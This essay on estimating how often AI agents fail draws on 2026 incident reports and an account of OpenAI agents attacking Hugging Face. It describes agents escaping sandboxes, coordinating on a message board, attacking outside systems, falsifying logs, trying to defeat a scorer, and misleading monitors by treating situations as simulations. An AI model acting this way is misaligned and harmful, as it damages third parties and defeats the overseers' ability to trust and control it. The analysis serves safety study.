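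*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion: the required reliability is often near or beyond the limit of what people can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again before it fails.

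In a simple version of that reasoning, someone with no idea of a system's failure rate treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* − 1 clean runs, they should put the chance of failure at run *n* at 1/(*n* + 1), the same as in the table's slower repair schedule. Here the chance falls only because the observer grows more confident in the system, since nobody has repaired it. Even so, this observer should expect the system to fail eventually.

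The observer would reach a different conclusion if they had some reason to think the rate might be exactly zero. If they give that possibility a 10% chance and spread the rest evenly as before, 3,000 clean runs raise the 10% to 99.7%. But it rises only because the tests rule out high rates. If the alternative to zero is a rate of one in a million, the same 3,000 runs leave the 10% almost unchanged. The observer therefore needs a reason other than testing to believe the rate is zero.

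In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software goes into use. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but states that showing extreme reliability this way is very hard, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

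Measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that people can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Many uses of software also don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. If the owner of a booking assistant would accept one bad booking in 1,000, about 3,000 realistic test runs are enough, which a company can do in a day.

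### What Rice's theorem rules out

A mathematical proof can give the reason that testing can't. People sometimes cite a theorem published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 as evidence that such proofs are impossible. Rice's theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine whether each possible program has it.

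No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print the number 7. For any program, we can write a second one that runs the first with its output hidden and then prints 7. The second program prints 7 only if the first one finishes, so a checker that could always predict the 7 could also tell whether any program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The same argument works if "prints 7" becomes "deletes the database".

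But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program, so people can still prove things about particular programs. It's easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print 3 will never print 7, and the developers of CompCert proved much more about a working compiler. A checker can also avoid this limit by sometimes answering "don't know". Engineers who run only the programs it approves will reject some safe ones but never run one with the forbidden behaviour.

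The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of states, so in principle somebody could check them all. The obstacle is the amount of work, since a single kilobyte of memory has more possible states than anyone could count.

Rice's theorem also doesn't imply that a particular system will fail or tell us how often it would, so it can't support the word "eventually". The lack of an exact definition of harmful advice is a bigger obstacle to proving a language model safe than the theorem is.

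### Ten runs in 122

For language models, then, most of the evidence has to come from watching what they do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, recorded a failure rate by accident in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet.

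In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
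| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% is an average of very different models, so it would have changed if AISI had run Mythos 5 more or less often. The five other models had no failures in their 44 runs, but if those runs were split equally, each model had only about nine. A model that fails more than one time in four could still complete nine runs without a failure.

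The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

Several conditions made such behaviour more likely:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools.
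- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.
- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.
- Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems alone or not to deceive people.
- Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

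Ordinary users often give agents internet access, but they rarely ask the agents to break into anything, and the filters are on. The rate in everyday use is therefore almost certainly far below 8%. These runs can't show how far below, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. A much lower rate might still matter, since even at 0.008%, a million runs a day would produce about 80 cases daily.

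### What to divide by

Anthropic's review of its own tests shows how much a rate depends on the denominator. The company began reviewing old cyber tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

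That search had missed a set of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, the January run in which Claude Opus 4.6 could not end its task. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed more closely without finding anything else as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million.

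The numerator rose by one run, but the rate was almost 3,000 times lower because the first scan had found nothing worth a closer look in about 98% of the larger collection. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance. That would require dividing by the number of runs in which the internet was open, the task was to break into something and the intended target was out of reach.

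The number of incidents is uncertain too, because some may have been missed. The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Models that review transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tested a separate monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat nothing as real. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

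A model's failure rate can also vary widely between settings. In a simulation Anthropic built to reproduce the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the three models attacked.

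### Counts without denominators

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The cases on the list depend largely on how METR gathered them. It took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave most, because fewer of their cases would be on the list if Anthropic had published less.

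None of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that hid its actions well would have been much less likely to be listed, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

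Even a properly measured failure rate may not be a share of all runs. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, cheating occurred in 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. If a model succeeds in 25 of 100 runs and cheats only in four of those successes, it has cheated in 16% of its successes but 4% of its runs. If it can't do a task honestly, all of its successes will involve cheating, even if it rarely succeeds.

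Counts are just as hard to compare over time. If reported incidents rise from 10 to 40 while the number of runs grows from one million to eight million, the rate has halved. Reports can also increase because more people are looking. Anthropic's cases dated from January onwards, but it looked for them only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testers, one of them AISI, disclosed cases on the same day in August. Other incidents become public months after they happen. Mint reports that a Claude model sent a false tip about a murder to a police website in Philadelphia in July, but the incident became public only in October.

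The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows something has happened, so they don't remove this delay. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. That would help companies count failures, and they already know how many runs to divide by.

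A single recorded incident is still enough to refute a claim that something never happens. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects incidents from public sources partly because behaviour seen in a laboratory test may never occur in real use. Larger collections, such as Wang and colleagues' 695 incidents, can also show which conditions recur. In 19 of the 22 incidents that Bouke examined, an environment that was supposed to be isolated had an open route to the internet. Even this pattern needs a comparison, because nobody knows how many environments had the same flaw but no incident. Perrow criticised accident investigations for leaving out this kind of comparison.

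Bouke also looked at 102 evaluations of agents and found that none recorded everything needed to work out the chance of each outcome at each attempt. In 79 of them, the published results did not separate running out of attempts from failing. Only 11 scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones. The distinction matters because an agent that tries something forbidden in 40% of runs and gets through in 5% of those succeeds in 2% of runs, the same rate as an agent that tries in 2% of runs and always gets through. Better barriers would help most with the second agent, while the first would become dangerous if anyone weakened the barriers it already faces.

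Such figures are easy to misread even when both parts are available. Bouke cites the simulated bank as a case where researchers measured both, but the gap between attempts and successes may only reflect how they divided the runs.

### Systems that recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Regulators could have repeated the test thousands of times without discovering how much the cars emitted on the road. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

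Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 3,000 tests, only about 300 of them provide evidence about what it does when it thinks the situation is real. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in such situations is 1 in 100, rather than the 1 in 1,000 that 3,000 passes would seem to show. If it recognises every test, passing them sets no upper limit on that rate.

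Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, whenever the model took a severely harmful action, it believed that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it took the people or systems it met for bots or actors. Since the environment really was a simulation, the exercise might overstate how often the model would act harmfully in real use.

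Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way on the real internet. In one incident that Anthropic found, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early on, it had noted in its reasoning that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

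Other models responded to different cues. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. In reruns, it acted against the target about 69% of the time, and adding a record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the figure to about 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. The internal research model, which had stopped in 5.5% of reruns, never stopped when researchers made the company look fictitious. It always stopped when they inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real.

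A test therefore measures a model's response to a particular set of cues, and testers have to guess which cues will matter. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic has since added one to its tests for new models and expects that the tests still have other gaps.

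## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was unintentionally running many cyber exercises that could not be solved within the rules. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of its agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and what reasons they recorded. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The second is a technical report by OpenAI, which covers events from April onward and includes the company's decisions. Both give times in UTC.

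### Tasks that nobody could solve

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a target program and names one flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, and submit it as proof. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and gave some agents enough budget to run for days.

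This design assumes that every task has a solution. But a real flaw can still be useless to an attacker, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The goal was at fault here, because it required a result that the agents could not produce by the permitted means.

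The agents were also unusually slow to give up. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The shared package store

Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from other agents. Programmers usually download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public sites. OpenAI instead ran its own package store, using a product called Artifactory, so that agents could get packages without contacting the internet directly.

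The arrangement depended on agents using the store only to fetch software, but they could leave text in it too, and previously unknown flaws let some of them reach the internet through it. Sharing one store also connected the agents, since they could see traces of each other's requests.

Agents had discovered this during training. On 12 May one of them needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the store, and on 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over it. Their activity became so heavy that the store broke down on 4 July.

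OpenAI's security staff took the store offline, blocked the route to administrator rights and started a clean replacement. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, assuming these repairs had restored the isolation. But the agents could still leave text in the new store, which also had other undiscovered flaws. Agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

### The message board

That evening one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. It had noticed other agents using the store, so it left a request for ideas where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, an average of almost 60 per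 participating agent.

OpenAI had meant the agents to be fully isolated from one another, so the assumption that failed here was about their connections. This failure let a small minority of the agents pool their efforts. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% of them used the board. The board let those agents use one another's discoveries, whereas alone each would have had to find its own way around its task.

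The agents became fairly organised. They claimed jobs, asked others to hold off and vetoed plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. But the organisation often failed. In one case an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

### A check that did not exist

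Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that they could work out the flags from public information, and another agent later confirmed it. The agents now had a way to get the answer to any task and could have submitted their flags and stopped.

The agents carried on because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would also check the record of each agent's actions to see whether it had used the intended flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the flags alone would have earned full marks.

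The agents therefore spent the next days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. One with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Its three main approaches were replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that tried them, so coordinators looked for volunteers that had nearly used up their budgets. One message gave a volunteer permission to proceed if it accepted "permadeath". After an early volunteer went silent, other agents posted warnings not to repeat its experiment.

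OpenAI's instructions relied on agents treating the rule about the intended flaw as a limit on what they should do. The agents' goal was a passing score, and they treated the rule as one more obstacle to it. (If they had known how the scoring really worked, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have recorded some very impressive results.)

### The break-in and its end

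Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found 14 working access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information. Another agent reproduced this, and hundreds stopped their other projects to join in. By about 4 p.m. an agent was running its own commands on a Hugging Face server. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

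Hugging Face's designers had also assumed that an uploaded dataset would be material for their servers to process, but some datasets gave the agents access to the servers themselves. Links between Hugging Face's internal systems then let the agents move from one to the next. According to OpenAI, they ran commands in 41 places in the data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to other parts of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents worked partly from a sandbox they had broken into on 9 July, which another organisation rented from the cloud company Modal.

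At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the later analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know which. It is very unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. In those six days, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

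Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said it had notified law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

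OpenAI learned the answer because agents had also begun attacking its own infrastructure, which set off an alert on 19 July. Some of these agents, which ran on a different internal model, had used material that earlier agents left in the store to regain administrator rights. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation.

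### Why they joined, and who declined

At first people thought the agents were looking for test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would help them pass the test. It also quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues changed that account after looking at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their recorded reasoning, 97 agents showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These motives overlap, since the record of an old run might reveal both an answer and how the scorer judged it. The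 researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions online.

Models like these write out their reasoning before they act, and in that reasoning the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted that its instructions covered only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another recognised the same limit, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

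Few agents let such thoughts stop them. One called the activity malicious and kept out of it. Another stayed in the attack but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a stolen account, and an agent involved in the hacking vetoed the idea as social engineering. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on. None of them told one, and one reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

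Those transcripts come mostly from agents that had already used the board, so an agent that accepted that its task was impossible and stopped would not be among them. "Few declined" therefore describes the agents that had looked for a way around their task, not all the agents OpenAI launched. The evidence that these agents knew they were out of bounds also comes from a close reading of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

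### How much the investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dates from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's response and how training had produced the behaviour. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation had arguably missed the most important parts.

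OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, so many of the others are paraphrased. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

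The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although it was one of the two models in the attack. Wijk said in the New York Times article carried by The Indian Express that its main problem was that it was "very credulous", and the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. The model also made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

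The records are not fully reliable either. At least 96 of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified. All of these were small, obvious tests, but a skilful falsification would be harder to find. OpenAI reported that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This conflicts with the transcripts unless those logs are separate from them or OpenAI was describing other runs.

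Each visit changed the investigators' conclusions. They discovered the successful falsifications only on the third visit, when OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts. By OpenAI's estimate, the earlier set had covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The order of events and the existence of the joint projects are well supported, because messages on the board can be matched to the agents that wrote them. The percentages for motives and attitudes are much less reliable.

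### Three explanations

Some people see the attack as a failure of alignment, meaning that training had given the models aims or habits their designers did not want. OpenAI found some evidence for this when it reviewed its training runs. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied it instead and earned a reward. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure both became more common over the runs that contributed to the incident.

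Cotra, speaking only for herself, said the incident felt more than halfway from the test gaming known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She later explained that she did not expect a takeover within six months. She forecasts that by then agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment of themselves running inside an AI company.

Many security practitioners blame OpenAI for neglecting ordinary precautions. OpenAI had put tens of thousands of agents, with their hacking filters off, on one shared service that had already failed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, similarly said in the New York Times article that The Indian Express republished that AI companies often ignore established safety practices from other industries.

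Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that people should treat AI as a normal technology, agree that known methods of control would have prevented this attack, but they don't think the problem of controlling more capable agents is solved. They expect extra work on control to help more than extra work on alignment. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

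Others call it a normal accident, Perrow's term for several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. Before the two reports appeared, Silicon Prairies argued that people should expect and even welcome such incidents, because the Morris worm led to the first computer emergency response team. OpenAI's own account comes close to calling the attack a normal accident, describing "a rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

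The three explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | Same models, strong barriers | Better-trained models, weak barriers | Next incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of alignment | Agents keep trying to get out, and more capable ones may succeed | Few attempts | Wherever similar training meets a blocked goal |
| Neglected security | Attempts fail and do little harm | Some agent eventually gets out | Wherever a company leaves known weaknesses open |
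| Normal accident | This route closes, but another combination of faults appears | Fewer accidents, but still some | Somewhere nobody is looking, perhaps in a new safeguard |

The repairs of early July come closest to a test of the alignment and security explanations. OpenAI strengthened the barriers, and within two days agents had built a new message board and found another way onto the internet. Alignment researchers would expect agents to keep trying, but security practitioners can reply that strong barriers were never tested, because the agents still shared one store.

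An agent's behavior also depends heavily on its instructions. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of its previous level when the model had the harness and standing instructions of Codex, the company's coding product. Nobody had retrained the model, so any tendency it had learned in training was not fixed. OpenAI made this measurement itself and has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

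The idea of a normal accident explains some details well. OpenAI built the package store partly to keep agents off the internet, but the agents used it to get online. They attacked Hugging Face because of a supposed safeguard against cheating. It is harder to accept that this combination of events was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the model to persist, and every agent used the store, so these things were bound to coincide, as they already had in June. Perrow also excluded accidents caused by large, avoidable mistakes, which is another reason to doubt that this was a normal accident.

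Alignment best explains why the agents tried to get out, and security best explains why they succeeded. The two causes also seem to have made each other worse. The research model had trained during the weeks when the old store gave agents an unintended message board and internet access. OpenAI says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made the idea of using them more obvious in July. If so, closing the security gap that existed in May did not remove the habit the model had learned from it.

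### How much of it was unforeseen?

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. The responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

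On 26 May, OpenAI's agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's credentials on the same platform.

Outsiders had also given warnings. ExploitGym's creators had said that many of its tasks might be impossible, and researchers had documented for years that models cheat on tests they can't pass honestly.

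The people making decisions did not always have this knowledge. After the breakdown of 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating. Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that each team saw a different kind of problem. A researcher might see odd behaviour in a transcript, a security system might register suspicious logins, and an engineer might see that a service had stopped working. Each team could deal with its own problem without anyone asking whether the evaluation should continue.

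Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which describes how each time NASA decided a problem was manageable, that decision became a reason to accept the next problem. The comparison fits the June alert well but the July restart less well, because the leaders did not know about the problem at the time of the restart. Singh also thinks that saying the agents "went rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions it created.

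Before the July run began, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate, reach the internet without permission and gain administrator rights over the shared store. The scale seems to have been a surprise. Cotra wrote that she began the investigation expecting to find a few agents that had got out separately, and had not imagined hundreds working together or giving up their own tasks to help the others. OpenAI might have stopped the attack without foreseeing any of that, because ending the run and keeping it off the store required only what its responders knew on 27 June.

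## What makes unforeseen behaviour rarer

Airlines have spent decades making sure that something changes after warnings like the ones OpenAI had. Their record is the strongest evidence that people can make accidents rare in a complex system.

### Airliners

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents in 998 million departures since 1959. Most of the accidents happened long ago. In the table, the 31 is Boeing's own figure, and the rest are estimates based on its totals, regional rates and reported changes between decades.

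| Years | Fatal accidents | Departures | Fatal accidents per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2005 | about 550 | about 480 million | 1.15 |
| 2006–2015 | about 60 | about 230 million | 0.27 |
| 2016–2025 | 31 | about 290 million | 0.11 |

At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before being on a flight with a fatal accident.

Boeing leaves out Air India Flight 171, which crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the decade's count only from 31 to 32, but it would raise the number of people killed on board in 2025 from 67 to 308. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counts propeller aircraft as well as jets and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025.

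Part of the improvement comes from how the airline industry learns from each accident. Under an international agreement, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Since 2001, a group of specialists has met every year to sort the previous year's accidents into standard categories, so that an airline in Peru and a manufacturer in France mean the same thing by "loss of control". Officials and companies use the categories to choose remedies and check whether they worked. This work depends on prompt investigation reports, and AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* says IATA is worried about widespread delays in finishing them.

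Manufacturers also redesigned the aircraft. In the early jet age, crews often flew working aircraft into hillsides they couldn't see. Designs from 1980 onward added better navigation displays and a system that warns of rising ground. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the rate of such accidents 87% lower for these designs than for the previous generation. From 1988, some airliners also had computers that processed the pilots' commands and kept the aircraft within safe limits of speed and angle. Fatal losses of control are 91% rarer in that generation than in the one before. The limits apply whatever the reason for a pilot's command, so they also work against mistakes that nobody predicted.

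Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025. The generations also do different work. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) notes that older aircraft often carry cargo. Two of the three fatal accidents on Boeing's list for 2025 involved cargo aircraft more than 30 years old. Airlines also improved their training from the 1980s, teaching junior officers to challenge a captain's mistakes and captains to listen.

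Aviation also changes slowly. The newest generation of airliners entered service in 1988 and still made only 59% of flights in 2025, so airlines could learn about its faults over millions of flights before most passengers depended on it. Software makers who replace their product every few months never build up that much experience with one version.

With the Boeing 737 MAX, the industry still didn't act on the lessons of one accident in time to prevent another. The aircraft's automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. In October 2018 a false reading led to a crash in Indonesia. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while investigators worked, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people. Boeing then changed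 MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't overpower the pilots.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

Airliners run mostly on conventional software, so their safety record can't show whether learned systems can be equally safe. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its cars rely heavily on learned systems to recognise what is around them and choose how to drive.

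*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers wrote it. They divided crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas.

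In about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That is 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected at the human rate, though allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that crashes causing injury were 81% rarer. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for people, but the sample was small.

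The comparison depends on which crashes are counted. During the years studied, companies had to report even minor crashes, whereas human drivers fail to report around half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each account and kept only the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. For the difference to disappear, they would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 of Waymo's crashes. If anything, the method may make Waymo's crash rate look too high compared with that of human drivers, because people often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

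Another criticism, made in a Streetsblog USA headline (2026), is that human drivers are a "way too low" bar. The human average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a sober, careful driver would also beat it. The study also gives no rate for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish how far their cars drive.

Fifty million miles is also too short a distance to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. EVwire reports that Waymo claims 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers over 220 million miles, to March 2026, or 45 fewer. That implies Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 48.

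These rates apply only to the kinds of roads Waymo was driving on when they were measured. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, after the period the IIHS study covered. A year later, California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

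### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

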